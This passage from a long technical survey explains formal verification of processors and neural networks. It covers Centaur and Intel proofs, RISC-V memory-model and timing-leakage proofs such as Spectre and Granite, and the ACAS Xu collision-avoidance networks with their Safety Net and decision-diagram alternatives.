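| SHR G7, G2, G3 | Shift the destination right | G7 = 0x0000_0123_4567_89AB |
| SHL G2, G7, G3 | Shift it back to the left | G2 = 0x0123_4567_89AB_0000 |
| OR G2, G2, G6 | Put the source bits in the gap | G2 = 0x0123_4567_89AB_7788 |
| ROR G7, G2, G3 | Rotate right by the count | G7 = 0x7788_0123_4567_89AB |
| OR RCX, G7, G7 | Copy the result to RCX | RCX = 0x7788_0123_4567_89AB |

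The negation gives the shift amount for building a mask. The lowest six bits of −16 encode 48, and shifting 64 ones right by 48 leaves 16 ones, one for each source bit that has to move in. The specification of SHRD includes none of these steps, and the run above shows only that it agrees with the implementation for one set of values.

For the proof, the simulator fills RCX with variables c₀ to c₆₃, RDX with d₀ to d₆₃ and the count with k₀ to k₇. If the count were fixed at 16, the lowest bit of the result would be c₁₆. With a variable count, it is an expression that selects one of the 64 bits of RCX according to k₀ to k₅. The highest bit of the result is c₆₃ if the masked count n is 0, and dₙ₋₁ otherwise. Running the specification on the same variables gives a second expression for each bit. The SAT solver then searches for values of the variables that make the two expressions differ for any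 of the 64 bits.

One query covers all 2¹³⁶ possible combinations of two 64-bit operands and an 8-bit count. The simulation uses each uop's short specification instead of its circuit.

### Keeping each query small

Centaur splits the decoding lemma by opcode and by a few of the decoder's internal settings, which gives a few thousand cases. Goel and colleagues report that GL and the SAT solver take 5 to 10 seconds per case. At that rate, 3,000 cases would take one machine about four to eight hours, but the cases are independent and can run on many machines at once.

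The microcode lemma needs a legal instruction to start from. An x86 instruction has many fields, and some combinations are illegal, so writing one out by hand would be tedious. For SHRD, the engineer specifies only the name, opcode, operand size, processor mode and two registers, and asks for a variable count. The framework then gives GL the claim that every instruction matching this description causes a decoding exception. This claim should be false, and a counterexample is an instruction that decodes properly. The framework takes the missing values from the counterexample and then turns the count back into a variable. This usually takes about 10 seconds, even for vector instructions with complicated encodings.

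Before attempting the main proof, the framework also checks that the instruction always produces the same uop operations in the same order. The data and registers may vary, although the SHRD example fixes the registers. If the operations could vary too, the simulator might have to handle an addition, a shift and a jump at the same step, and the expressions would grow with every uop. The framework uses a counterexample from one GL query to find a possible sequence, then runs another query to show that no other sequence can occur. Without the second query, fixing the sequence could silently exclude legal cases.

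A single proof can still leave several options variable. VPSHRDQ applies the same kind of shift to vectors of 64-bit elements, and a masking mode determines whether elements the mask register leaves out keep their old values or become zero. Goel and colleagues left the count, the mask register and the masking mode variable in the proof of the 512-bit version. This version has seven uops, fewer than SHRD, but each does much more, so proving their circuits correct took more work.

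### The uops that still need a person

Goel and colleagues estimate that about ten percent of uops and operations still need human help, which would be roughly 60 on a project with about 600 uops. These include division, square root, and floating-point addition, multiplication and fused multiply-add, which computes a × b + c in one operation.

A BDD proof of floating-point addition needs help because the circuit must align the operands before adding them. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which holds its digits. In decimal, adding 4.56 × 10² to 1.23 × 10⁵ requires moving 4.56 three places to the right, because the exponents differ by three. The circuit does the same in binary. The exponents therefore determine which mantissa bits are added together, and no single BDD order suits every alignment.

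Hunt and Swords (2009), in *Centaur Technology Media Unit Verification*, solved this by splitting the inputs according to the difference between the exponents. Most cases cover a single difference and contain either only additions or only subtractions of magnitudes. Differences too large for the mantissas to overlap are grouped together, and special values such as infinity have their own cases. This gave 138 cases for single precision, 298 for double and 858 for extended, each with its own BDD order. A further proof shows that the cases cover every legal input. Network verifiers also split proofs into cases, by whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input through.

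In *Verifying Centaur's Floating Point Adder*, Swords (2008) reports that without the case split, building the single-precision diagrams took two to four hours and double precision was out of reach. With the split, single precision took eight minutes and the other two formats took an hour each. Hunt and Swords chose the cases without using knowledge of Centaur's particular design, so they expected the same split to work on new adders.

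The adder proof found a bug that affected only one pair of extended-precision numbers, in either order. There are about 2¹⁶⁰ pairs of 80-bit operands, so random testing would almost certainly have missed it.

For multiplication, Centaur divides the circuit as well as the inputs. Its multipliers use Booth encoding, which rewrites one factor b as a sum of digits dᵢ multiplied by powers of 2ᵏ. The product then becomes

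a × b = Σ (dᵢ × a) × 2ᵏⁱ

and the circuit forms each small multiple dᵢ × a, then adds them in a tree. GL proved lemmas about signals at intermediate points in this process. ACL2 combined them into a proof that the circuit carries out the Booth algorithm, and a separate proof showed that the algorithm multiplies integers correctly. GL also handled the rounding for floating-point results. Even with this division, Slobodová and colleagues reported in 2011 that the 64-by-64-bit proofs took hours.

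Other methods can automate some of this work. *RP-Rewriter* (2020) describes a tool that relies entirely on rewriting. The tool recognises small adders inside the multiplier and replaces their gates with arithmetic on their inputs, such as the remainder after division by 2 for the sum. It has proved multipliers for two 1,024-bit numbers correct in under 10 minutes. *Automatic Formal Verification of Fused-Multiply-Add FPUs* (2005), by Jacobi, Weber and colleagues at IBM, presents a fully automated method for fused multiply-add. The method splits the inputs into cases and isolates the multiplier from the rest of the unit. Automation therefore depends on preparation that suits the circuit, and finding the right preparation can remain a research problem for years. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025) still addresses the adder trees in multipliers.

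Division is different because the number of clock cycles can depend on the operands. Simulating a fixed number of cycles isn't enough, so an engineer has to find an inductive invariant, a statement that remains true from one cycle to the next. If P is the property to prove and Q is the invariant, three conditions must hold:

- Every initial state satisfies Q.
- Q implies P.
- If Q holds in one cycle, it holds in the next.

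A simple divider repeatedly subtracts d from n, where q is the number of subtractions so far and r is what remains. The property P is that q and r are the correct quotient and remainder when the divider stops. P doesn't restrict the values before then, so assuming P in one cycle isn't enough to prove it for the next. A useful Q includes n = q × d + r with r at least 0. This is true at the start, when q is 0 and r is n. Each subtraction reduces r by d and increases q by 1, so q × d + r stays the same. If the divider stops only when r is less than d, then q and r are correct. The SAT solver can often check such conditions for a real circuit, but finding Q may require understanding how the circuit works.

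### How a failed attempt shows itself

A failed proof is most useful when it produces a counterexample. Swords and Davis's first model of the bit-counting code was wrong because it used multiplication without a size limit, while the C code keeps only 32 bits. The model gave the right answer for 0, 1, 7 and 23, but GL found three inputs on which it was wrong, including 0x80000000. For an execution unit, the framework can turn a counterexample into a waveform that shows designers how the signals change.

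A timeout is harder to interpret because the lemma may be true or false. Davis and colleagues name this as a weakness of bit-level proofs about microcode. Sometimes the cause is the way a function is written. If a function filters a list and calls itself separately in the branches for keeping and dropping an item, a simulator that follows both branches doubles its work with every item. Rewriting the function to make the call once removes the problem, and GL can use the new version after ACL2 proves that it equals the old one. A false equation can also exhaust memory if GL tries to build a diagram of every input on which the two sides differ. Swords and Davis offer a special comparison that keeps just one such input.

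GL may also stop with an indeterminate result. This happens, for example, when it tries to prove that half of an even integer equals that integer shifted right by one place, because its multiplication can't handle a symbolic integer times ½. The inputs it prints in such cases are probably not real counterexamples.

The most dangerous mistake is to write a hypothesis that no input can satisfy, because the theorem is then true whatever the circuit does. The coverage proof still succeeds, since there are no inputs to cover. Davis and colleagues therefore provide an optional check in which the SAT solver looks for a state that satisfies a microcode block's precondition. The search for a legal instruction gives similar protection, because if the engineer's description contradicts itself, GL will prove that every matching instruction causes an exception. Finding one acceptable state shows that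 the theorem is not vacuous, but the hypothesis may still exclude states that matter, so someone has to read it.

### Why processor hardware suits these tools

Hardware registers and signals have a fixed number of bits, so a claim about one uop is a finite theorem, however large. Most uops finish in a fixed number of clock cycles, such as two for the floating-point adder, so GL has to simulate only that many. Dividers and microcode loops need induction because they lack this fixed limit.

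It also helps if the implementation resembles the specification. Slobodová and colleagues describe this for comparisons between an RTL design and the transistors that implement it. If the storage elements match, the tools can compare the logic between them piece by piece. Otherwise, the comparison can become a search over all the states the two designs can reach.

Engineers can sometimes create the resemblance themselves. Hunt and Swords specified floating-point addition with shifts, bitwise operations and integer arithmetic, which made the specification easy to simulate alongside the circuit. A separate proof connected it to a clearer definition based on exact fractions, as the floating-point standard requires. The Booth algorithm has the same role for multipliers, as an intermediate step between the circuit's partial products and the single multiplication in the specification.

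## Judging a finished processor proof

A company that has finished proofs like these may call its processor "formally verified", whether they cover one multiplier or a whole core. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use the phrase for many different things and that verified systems can still have bugs. Someone judging such a claim should find the theorem and check which part of the design it covers, what specification it uses, what it assumes about the rest of the chip, and which kinds of failure the specification cannot express.

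### Intel's execution cluster

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel used proof instead of most testing on one large part of the Core i7, its flagship processor at the time. Intel divides a processor core into four "clusters". The front end fetches and decodes instructions, the out-of-order cluster schedules micro-operations (uops), the memory cluster handles loads and stores, and the execution cluster computes results. The proofs covered only the execution cluster, which carries out more than 2,700 distinct uops. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any time, and the work took about twenty person-years in total. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that the team was about as large as a normal testing team for one cluster, or perhaps slightly larger.

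Engineers normally rely on coverage-driven testing. They list every interesting situation they can think of and run random inputs, biased towards those situations, until nearly all have occurred. They hope the same inputs will also reach situations nobody thought of. Intel had generally added proofs on top of this testing, and the proofs looked like poor value because the tests found most of the bugs. Verifying only part of a design saves little testing, because testers still use the listed situations to judge whether their inputs are reaching the unlisted ones.

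Intel dropped coverage-driven testing for the execution cluster but kept the simple early tests and a moderate amount of stress testing. Simulation could test only a limited amount anyway, because a model of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation before manufacture, on a large server farm, added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real chip.

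Each uop theorem states that the circuit's result equals the specification if certain constraints hold. Some constraints concern the cluster's internal state, and the team proved these with an invariant of roughly 800 parts. Others describe what the rest of the chip sends to the cluster, which a proof about the cluster alone can't establish. The team turned each of these assumptions into an automatic check that ran during full-chip simulations, and the checks exposed many that needed correcting. A reader of any proof about part of a chip can ask whether its assumptions about the rest of the chip were tested in a similar way.

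The proofs found a variety of bugs, but Kaivola and colleagues think that the bugs they missed are more instructive. There were five:

| Bug | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point store signalled an event wrongly for negative infinity when its data came directly from another unit | First chips | The specification left this condition open |
| When two threads broadcast a mode setting at the same moment, both ended up with the same value | First chips | The team had not yet verified this logic |
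| Some loads raised the wrong kind of fault | First chips | The cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong |
| An operation raised a precision flag when it should not have | Full-chip simulation | The circuit and the specification both reused older material and missed a design change |
| Reading a stored constant corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Full-chip simulation | The team had not yet verified this logic |

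Intel corrected the three bugs in the first chips before the design reached production quality, and no other cluster had so few at that stage. For two of the five bugs, the proof did not exist yet, and for the other three, the specification was wrong, so none came from a false theorem. Kaivola and colleagues believe that mechanically comparing their specifications with the simulator used for testing would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors.

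The fault bug shows that verifying a cluster against its own specification is not enough, because every part can meet its specification while the chip gives the wrong answer. Centaur's proofs extend to whole instructions, so they can expose some mismatches between parts, but they would not have caught this bug because it involved a load from memory.

### What Centaur assumed

Besides the missing zero operands and the ignored mask register, Goel and colleagues report vector instructions that failed to raise an exception during decoding. Some of these instructions are invalid with one of the two masking modes, so the processor should have rejected them when a program selected that mode. Centaur's earlier proofs about single units had found other errors, such as the adder bug.

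Goel and colleagues are equally specific about what they did not verify, naming memory access and uop scheduling as the largest gaps. Their model of load and store uops is hand-written, and nobody proved that the caches and the rest of the memory system behave like it. Some exceptions, such as page faults, arise in hardware outside the verified blocks. The proof also assumes that the scheduler gives each uop the result of the correct earlier uop, and that the hardware tracks which physical register holds which value.

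Centaur's theorem covers a single instruction running without interference. In the three-stage teaching machine, the second add has to stall until the first has written rb. Without the stall, the second add would read the old value of rb and put 2 in ra instead of 3. Each instruction would still work correctly by itself, so the faulty machine would satisfy a theorem of this kind.

### Several cores sharing a memory

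Lee and Kang's July 2026 proof is mainly about such interactions. It connects the out-of-order cores to a RISC-V model through a simpler in-order core.

The specification has to define which effects of reordering may be visible to a program. Suppose memory locations x and y both hold 0. One core stores 1 in x and then 1 in y, while another loads y and then x. If both cores worked strictly in order, the second could never get 1 from y and 0 from x, because x is set to 1 first. An out-of-order core can get this result if the address for its first load isn't ready. It does the second load first and reads 0 from x, the other core performs both stores, and the delayed load then reads 1 from y.

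RISC-V allows this result when x and y are different locations, but not when they are the same, because the program would then read a newer value followed by an older one. The core therefore keeps its unfinished loads in program order. When it learns a load's address, it checks for later loads from the same address that have already run, then discards and reruns them. The proof has to show that these checks leave only results that the RISC-V model allows, whatever the other cores do in the meantime.

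The proof could succeed for an incorrect processor if the RISC-V model were too loose, and would fail for a correct one if the model were too strict. Lee and Kang therefore required their language-model agents, which were based on Claude and Codex, to get approval before changing the agreed specifications or hardware design. The agents could freely change invariants and helper lemmas, because these don't affect the final theorem. When the agents adapted an existing memory model, the researchers compared about 500 lines of the new definitions with the original by hand.

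One agent found an error in a specification that the researchers had written. An intermediate model between the real core and the in-order one no longer recorded when a load was waiting to go to memory, so it allowed behaviours that the in-order core did not. The agent gave examples and proposed the right correction. The error could not have produced a false theorem, because the next refinement in the chain would have failed.

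Another agent made a mistake in the RISC-V model itself while adding atomic instructions, which read and write a location in one indivisible step. Its version placed each atomic write after all of the core's earlier stores, but the hardware can make an atomic write visible while an earlier store to a different address is still waiting. The researchers suggested a better rule, and the agent adapted it. Here too the mistake made the model too strict, so it would have shown up as a failed proof. An equally small mistake that made the model too permissive might have gone unnoticed.

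The theorem leaves out several parts of a commercial processor:

- It uses abstract models of data and instruction memory, with no caches. A real memory system would have to meet the same specification, including the rule that it serves one core's requests to a given address in order.
- The core has no register renaming, which lets instructions that reuse a register name proceed independently.
- It also lacks superscalar execution, in which a core handles several instructions in the same cycle.

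Lee and Kang's proof does not yet cover caches or superscalar processors. They expect to add caches using existing proofs, and they argue that one step of a superscalar processor could correspond to several steps of their present models.

Lee and Kang generate the Rocq version of the core and the hardware source from the same description. The theorem is about the Rocq version, so a chip's correctness would also depend on the generator. In their tests, the synthesized core passed the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports, which exclude loads and stores smaller than a word. Tests with two cores produced the reorderings they intended to allow.

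### When proofs become cheap

Kaivola and colleagues called finding hardware invariants "something of a black art". Language models can now help with it, and an automatic checker can reject their bad suggestions. *CIll* (2026) describes a tool that gives a language model the RTL source of a processor and asks for extra assertions that might strengthen a proof. A model checker, a program that searches the states a design can reach, then determines whether each assertion is true and inductive. The tool is meant for RISC-V cores that ordinary solvers can verify only in part, such as a small single-stage core for which 5 of 95 checks had remained unsolved.

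A language model can also improve the checker itself. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes IC3-Evolve, in which a language model rewrites a model checker's search rules before the checker is used. People can inspect the changes, and the finished checker runs without the language model.

The largest example so far is in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved certain security properties of 123 compiled open-source libraries. The work also exposed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs total 180 million lines. No person could review that much, but nobody needs to if a trusted program checks every step.

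People need to read the theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs for libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The proofs show that, in a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, each program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

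Much of the specification was therefore the same for every library, and the test programs already existed, which helps explain how one project could cover 123 libraries. The shared specification also limits what the proofs establish, because an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. Specifications for neural networks are often incomplete in the same way.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who asked an AI model to formalize a software library and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't settle whether the code is correct.

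Intel's list of missed bugs supports them. Faster proof writing could have prevented only the two that escaped because the team had not finished.

### Secrets that leak through timing

A correct specification can also leave out something important. An ISA describes what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, which let IBM's six models run the same programs at different speeds. But in 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that used timing to extract secret data from processors that met their ISAs.

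Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, explains a simple form of Spectre with a program like this one:

```
if (input < A.size)
    y = A[input]
    z = B[y]
```

The program checks that the input is within the array A before using it. Suppose the memory beyond the end of A holds a secret and an attacker supplies an input pointing there. The attack also uses the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data. A load takes a few cycles if its data is in the cache and may take hundreds if not.

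1. The processor predicts that the check will succeed and carries on before it knows the answer.
2. It loads the secret into y.
3. It loads B[y], which brings a part of B into the cache. Which part depends on the secret.
4. It discovers that the check has failed and undoes both loads, so the registers look as if neither had happened.
5. The cache still holds that part of B. By timing later loads, the attacker can find out which part it is and learn something about the secret.

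This processor would pass the correctness proofs described so far, because the secret escapes through information that their translation to an ISA state discards. The translation drops everything a programmer can't see, including the contents of the cache, and extra clock cycles count only as stuttering.

Refinement also doesn't rule out leaks of secret data. An ISA often lets the processor choose after which instruction to respond to an interrupt, a signal from a device. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) describes a hypothetical processor that responds immediately if a secret bit is 1 and waits otherwise. The ISA allows either choice, so the processor refines it, but anyone who can see when the interrupt takes effect learns the bit. The leak appears only when one compares two runs with different secrets, and refinement considers one run at a time.

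### Leakage contracts

A hardware-software leakage contract adds the missing part of the specification by listing, for each instruction, what an observer may learn from the processor's timing. In Reineke's example, a small processor takes one cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles for any other division, and the observer can see when each instruction finishes.

To state the condition, take two initial states s and s′ that have the same hidden parts, such as caches and predictors, but may have different registers and memory. Let "revealed" be the list of values that the contract gives away as the ISA runs from a state, and let "observed" be what the attacker sees as the real machine runs from it. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every such pair,

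revealed(s) = revealed(s′) implies observed(s) = observed(s′).

The table applies this to three possible contracts for the small processor.

| What a division may reveal | Does the processor satisfy the contract? |
|---|---|
| The dividend | No. Dividing the same number by 0 and by 42 takes different times |
| The divisor | Yes |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes, and the contract gives away less |

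Programmers must then ensure that nothing on the list depends on a secret. Under the second contract they must never divide by a secret number, but under the third they may if the number is always greater than 1. Reineke states the theorem that if the processor satisfies the contract and the program reveals no secrets under it, the program leaks nothing to that attacker on that processor. The leakage contract therefore divides a security proof between hardware and software, much as the uop specification divides Centaur's correctness proof.

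Cryptographers had followed informal rules of this kind for years, calling the practice "constant-time programming". They kept secrets out of branch conditions, memory addresses and the operands of instructions whose timing varies. Spectre showed that real processors can leak secrets even when a program's intended instructions follow all these rules, as those of the program above do.

Arm and Intel have since added processor modes in which the timing of certain instructions does not depend on their data. Reineke points out that these modes' guarantees still allow timing differences caused by speculation, and that expressing the guarantees precisely as leakage contracts remains an open problem.

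### Checking a design against a leakage contract

A proof of this condition would normally need to relate the hardware to the ISA, which is most of the work of proving the processor correct. Reineke describes a theorem that separates the two proofs. If the processor implements its ISA correctly, a verifier can apply the leakage contract to the instructions that the hardware completes, without using the ISA model. The LeaVe tool has verified three small open-source RISC-V cores this way, and another method has handled a simple out-of-order processor. Such a result gives the full guarantee only when combined with a separate proof that the processor implements its ISA correctly, so a reader should look for both.

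Other tools derive a leakage contract from a design. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) presents LeaSyn, which builds a contract by selecting from a user-supplied list of possible leaks. It considers only leaks from instructions that the program actually executes, which excludes Spectre. A contract derived from a design describes whatever that design leaks, so someone still has to decide whether programmers can accept those leaks.

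Researchers cannot yet use these methods on commercial processors. The designs are secret, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even the manufacturers to verify with current algorithms. Researchers test the chips instead. The tool Revizor looks for pairs of inputs that reveal the same values under a contract but leave different traces on the real chip, and work based on it has found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) applies similar testing to RTL before manufacture, when designers can still fix the leaks it finds.

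The most complete proof so far is Granite, which Lau and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers a pipelined processor with branch prediction, interrupts and input and output, and it proves correctness and the absence of timing leaks together in Rocq. The main idea is to require that some function f can predict the timing from public information alone:

timing(public, secret) = f(public), for every possible secret.

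The specification doesn't define f, so designers can choose any timing that doesn't depend on secrets. It treats interrupts the same way, requiring that a function that receives only public information determine when the processor responds.

One component is a multiplier that finishes in one cycle if either operand is zero and otherwise takes a fixed number of cycles. The leakage contract allows the processor to reveal only whether an operand was zero. To prove that a suitable f exists, Lau and colleagues use a second copy of the multiplier as f and give it made-up operands that match the real ones only in whether there is a zero. If the copy always finishes at the same time as the original, the timing can't depend on anything else about the operands. Each component has its own proof of this kind, and the rest of the processor's proof uses only that component's specification.

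Lau and colleagues also verified a program for the cipher Salsa20 and combined its proof with the processor's. The resulting theorem is that the hardware does not leak secrets through its timing when it runs this program. The leakage contract does not appear in the theorem, so readers don't have to check whether the contract was right.

The processor implements only a small subset of RISC-V instructions and runs a single thread, and programs can't modify their own code. The theorem covers differences in timing from one clock cycle to the next, but it doesn't rule out an attacker learning something by measuring the chip's power consumption.

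## Specifying a network that replaces a known function

A few neural networks have a specification almost as complete as a processor's instruction set. Engineers first computed the right outputs and stored them in a table, then trained a network to reproduce the table in less memory. The most studied example is aircraft collision avoidance.

### A table of advisories

ACAS X is a family of systems that track nearby aircraft and advise manoeuvres to avoid them. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, chooses among five horizontal advisories once a second. Four are left or right turns at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. The fifth, "clear of conflict", means no turn.

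Seven variables describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that the designers treated the problem as a Markov decision process. In such a model, each action leads from the current state to various next states with known probabilities, and the designers attach costs to bad outcomes such as near-collisions and needless alerts. Dynamic programming then works backwards through the encounter and gives every advisory a in every state s a score:

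Q(s, a) = immediate cost + expected value of the lowest Q in the next state

The best advisory is the one with the lowest score. (Some papers reverse the sign and take the highest.)

The full table ran to hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million states with five scores each. That still took over 2 gigabytes, and older certified aircraft computers needed a version under about 120 megabytes. Real distances and angles fall between the table's points, so the system also needs a rule for scoring them. Julian and colleagues describe a rule that uses the nearest point. The table and the rule together make a reference function.

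Their first network needed only 2.4 megabytes and chose the table's advisory at 98 percent of its points. Roughly correct scores were not enough to preserve the advisories, because the best two scores are often close together. Ordinary training preserved only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories. A training penalty that weighed errors more heavily if they could change the order of the scores raised this to between 90 and 94 percent.

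The single network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones. Each handles one of the five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, so it needs only the five remaining inputs.

### Ten properties or the whole table

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used a new solver to check ten hand-written properties of these networks. Each network had 300 ReLUs. Property 1 is the query about a distant, slow intruder that Albarghouthi uses as an example.

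| | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Held for 41, timed out for 4 |
| 2 | Same | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held |
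| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Held |
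| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

The team attributed the failure of property 2 to the property itself. They judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. For property 8, the solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network.

Most of the properties cover only a small part of a network's input space. Property 5 applies to distances from 250 to 400 feet and headings within a range of 0.005 radians, or about a third of a degree. With its limits on the other three inputs, it covers roughly one part in 180 million of its network's input space. Only property 7 covers a network's whole input space, and the solver ran out of time on it.

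With the table as a reference function, one can require full agreement instead:

for every input x, advisory(network, x) = advisory(table, x).

The table serves as the specification here, as the ISA does for a processor. But no network of this size is likely to match the table on every input, because training leaves some errors.

### Storing the exceptions

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, dealt with the errors by keeping part of the table. Their method, called a Safety Net, has five steps:

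1. Divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points of the table.
2. For each box, list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. Try to prove that the network's advisory is on this list for every input in the box.
4. If the proof fails, put the box and its table entries in a store.
5. At run time, look in the store first. If it contains the current input, use the table's answer, and otherwise run the network.

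A failed proof therefore increases memory use but does not make the system wrong. The method would work even with a poor network, although the store might become nearly as large as the table.

The team fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed no vertical separation. Only the distance and two angles still varied, which gave 304,000 boxes. Varying the speeds as well would have given about 37 million. A quick approximate check took about 15 minutes, and exact solvers needed another 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it could not settle. The team's two preferred networks agreed with the table on 95.4 and 95.8 percent of its points. The team argued that the chosen speeds are usually the worst case, but the proofs do not establish this.

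Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built complete Safety Nets for two simpler systems, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones (*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). Julian and Kochenderfer had released both as open-source stand-ins for the real systems, some of which were not public (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

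Christensen and colleagues ran each network at every point of its table and stored the points where it was wrong, rather than proving anything about boxes. They also trained each network on the entire table, because they wanted it to memorise the table. Training this way would be a mistake in most machine learning, because a network can memorise its examples and fail on new ones.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
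|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

### Points and boxes

Agreement at the table's points is generally weaker than agreement over boxes. Suppose the table gives "strong left" at both 1,000 and 1,100 feet. A network could match the table at both distances and still output "clear of conflict" at 1,050 feet. Running the network at the table's points would miss the error, but the proof for the box containing 1,050 feet would fail, and the box would go into the store.

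Christensen and colleagues avoid this problem by rounding every input to the nearest table point before consulting the store or the network. The tables have only about 2 million points for HCAS and 36 million for VCAS, so they could test every point, and the network never receives an untested input. The guarantee depends on the rounding, so anyone reviewing such a system should check that the deployed software does it.

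The reviewer should also check that rounding to the nearest table point is the right rule. Julian and colleagues say the ACAS Xu table is used this way, but Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate scores between points, and that their own rounding deliberately departs from this. The two rules can give different advisories for the same input, so the specification has to state which one applies.

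Box proofs are looser when the corners of a box have different advisories, because the network may then output any of them anywhere in the box, even at a corner where the table gives another. This resembles an ISA that leaves some results unspecified. In the 2021 study, 87 percent of the boxes had a single advisory, so the proof fully determined the network's output in them. The others lie along the borders between advisories, where an error is most likely.

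### Is the network needed?

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) shrink the tables without using a network or introducing any error. They use five tables, one for each previous advisory, each with nearly 90 million states. They write each state as 30 bits and, for each advisory, build a binary decision diagram that is true for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so large parts of the diagrams merge. To increase this merging, they number the values of each variable so that neighbouring values differ in only one bit. As in Centaur's proofs, the order of the variables matters, and a better order cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

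The team then checks that every state satisfies exactly one of the five diagrams. It generates a C program from the diagrams and compares the program with every entry in the table. The sizes below are for one previous advisory.

| | Size | Agreement with the table's advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | Complete |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | Partial |
| Networks with a Safety Net | At least 65 MB, estimated from earlier work | Complete |
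| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | Complete |

The diagrams are also faster. On one small circuit board, they took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for a network, though both are fast enough for a system that acts once a second.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the 2017 networks with the tables. The networks matched on 92 to 99 percent of the "clear of conflict" states but on only 57 to 70 percent of the states that need a turn. This is a good reason to distrust overall accuracy figures, since the easy states dominate them. However, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tables rather than poor learning. Julian and colleagues describe a table of 120 million states, with nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation, while the 2026 tables have about 450 million states and ten values.

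Boniol and colleagues also report that the tables violate several of the ten properties, and they ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. The conflict is smaller than it looks. Properties 5 and 7 fail only after previous advisories for which Katz and colleagues never proposed them. Properties 1 and 2 also fail, but they concern scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the diagrams can test only restated versions. The other six hold wherever the team tested them. They include property 8, which fits the 2017 finding that the network, not the table, was wrong there.

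The case against the network is even stronger for HCAS and VCAS. Christensen and colleagues compare their Safety Nets with a 4-gigabyte table, the size of a real ACAS X table, but the open-source systems have far fewer states. A plain list with one byte per point, enough to name the advisory, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The Safety Nets take 4.76 and 222.83 MiB. A more compact store could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to an estimated 20 MiB, but half a byte per point is enough for the nine VCAS advisories, which would reduce the list to about 17 MiB. The list would behave identically because the system rounds every input. A full-scale system would have many more states, so the comparison could come out differently.

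The best argument for a network is that it can keep the scores. ACAS Xu needs them when there are several intruders, because it may add up the scores for each one and choose the advisory with the lowest total. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot do this, and that adding the scores would make them much larger. However, a Safety Net guarantees only the advisory for one intruder, as these invented scores for two possible turns show:

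| | Table: left | Table: right | Network: left | Network: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder A | 10 | 12 | 5 | 12 |
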